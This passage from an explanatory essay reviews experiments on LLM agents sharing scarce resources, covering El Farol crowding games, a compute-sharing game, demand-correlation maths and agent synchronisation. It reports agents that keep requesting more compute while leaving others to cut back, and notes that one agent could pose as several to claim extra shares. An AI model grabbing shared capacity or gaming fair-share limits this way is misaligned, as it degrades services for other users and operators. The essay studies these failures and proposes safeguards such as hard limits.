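| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin becomes the better choice between capacities of three and four, about half the population, which is also where Johnson found his crossover. Neither strategy in this comparison uses intelligence. At high capacities, overload is low but much of the capacity goes unused, as when agents make an average of 3.5 requests in total against a capacity of six. Johnson's more specific comparisons are more informative. With room for two agents, for example, letting agents form groups reduced overload by 12 percentage points because the groups limited how many agents moved together.

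Johnson also reports that some agents profited greatly from the scarcity. When the resource had room for only one agent, followers "won" 84% of rounds, while the resource was overloaded in 92%. But in an overloaded round the game gave a point to agents that had stayed away, so roughly nine in ten of those wins must have come from rounds in which the winner got nothing from the resource.

Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) as evidence that the problem isn't limited to small models. In that study, four agents shared a resource with room for two. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, they would have overloaded it in 31%. These agents knew both the capacity and the number of players, so missing information can't explain the result.

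The comparison between large and small models is weak, however. Mori and Johnson gave the agents different personalities, which mattered more than model size. When three large-model agents competed for one place, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and other settings may have differed between the large-model and small-model runs, and they give no confidence intervals. The scoring also rewarded an agent as much for staying away from an overloaded resource as for getting a place, so avoiding overload wasn't the agents' goal. If three agents each flip a coin to decide whether to try for one place, the group earns the most points with a fair coin, which causes an overload half the time.

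Letting agents talk doesn't necessarily prevent overcrowding. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could exchange messages about going to the bar. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance fluctuated slightly above the limit.

### When asking for more always pays

In the El Farol problem, each agent does best by avoiding the crowd. Overload is harder to prevent when each agent gains by adding to it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each round, every agent asked for between two and eight units. If the total exceeded 20, the server reduced each allocation to

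units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)²

If each of the five agents asks for four units, each gets four. If one then asks for eight, the requests total 24, and that agent gets 5.6 units while the others get 2.8 each. By the same calculation, asking for eight is best for an agent whatever the others do. But if all five ask for eight, each gets only two, and half the server's power is wasted.

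Huang and colleagues gave the agents one of three instructions: prioritize their own work, prioritize avoiding the limit, or pursue both aims without a stated priority. Each version ran for five rounds, with three repetitions. After every round, the agents received a report on the allocations and the reduction. Agents told to prioritize their own work overloaded the server most, but none of the instructions eliminated the overload. Some agents kept their requests high and left others to cut back.

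The agents all need to ask for less, so using random numbers to make their choices differ wouldn't fix this. A server using max-min fair shares, as in fair queueing, would give each of the five agents four units even if they all asked for eight, and an agent would gain nothing by exaggerating. Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that such systems may need hard limits as well as instructions. To keep shares fair, an open service would also need a way to recognise when one agent poses as several.

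### From nine agents to ten thousand

A tendency to act alike that is invisible in a small group can overwhelm a service with thousands of clients. Mori and Johnson derive how much it matters. If *N* agents each send a request with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ* (zero if they are independent, one if they always match), the variance of total demand is

variance = *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

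With four agents, a correlation of 0.01 raises the variance by 3%, which none of these experiments could have detected. The effect is much larger with many agents. If 10,000 agents each have a one in a hundred chance of sending a request in any given second, the server receives an average of 100 requests a second. The standard deviation is about 10 if the agents are independent and about 100 if their correlation is 0.01. The larger variation could come from frequent moderate surges or rare enormous ones, and a rate limit on each agent would not prevent either kind.

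Agents in the experiments often received identical prompts and always had to choose at the same moment. Agents on the open web probably act less alike, because they arrive at different times with different tasks and histories. But two companies send most of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security sees, and their agents may react alike to the same error message or status page.

In the experiment with 16 jobs, the two servers also handled overload better than real ones do. Rejecting jobs used none of their capacity, and they completed as much work when crowded as at any other time. The agents could therefore waste capacity but couldn't cause a retry storm. The same behaviour could do much more damage on a real service.

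It is also hard to predict which agents will move together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when the description was a short numerical summary, but not when it was a histogram. Claude agents, at the stronger of two settings, synchronized with the histogram but not the summary. Even a single model's behavior varies over time. In the two-server experiment, the share of Luna agents that chose A without the success record ranged from 27% to 52% between runs of the same test. A result for one model and one status page is therefore weak evidence about the next version of either.

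An operator can look for correlation in its own traffic without identifying any agent. When many independent clients each send requests rarely, the variance of requests per second is close to the average. In the example above, both are about 100, and a correlation of 0.01 between clients would raise the variance to about 10,000. People's daily habits also raise the variance, so a ratio of variance to average that grows as agents make up more of the traffic would be stronger evidence than a high ratio alone.
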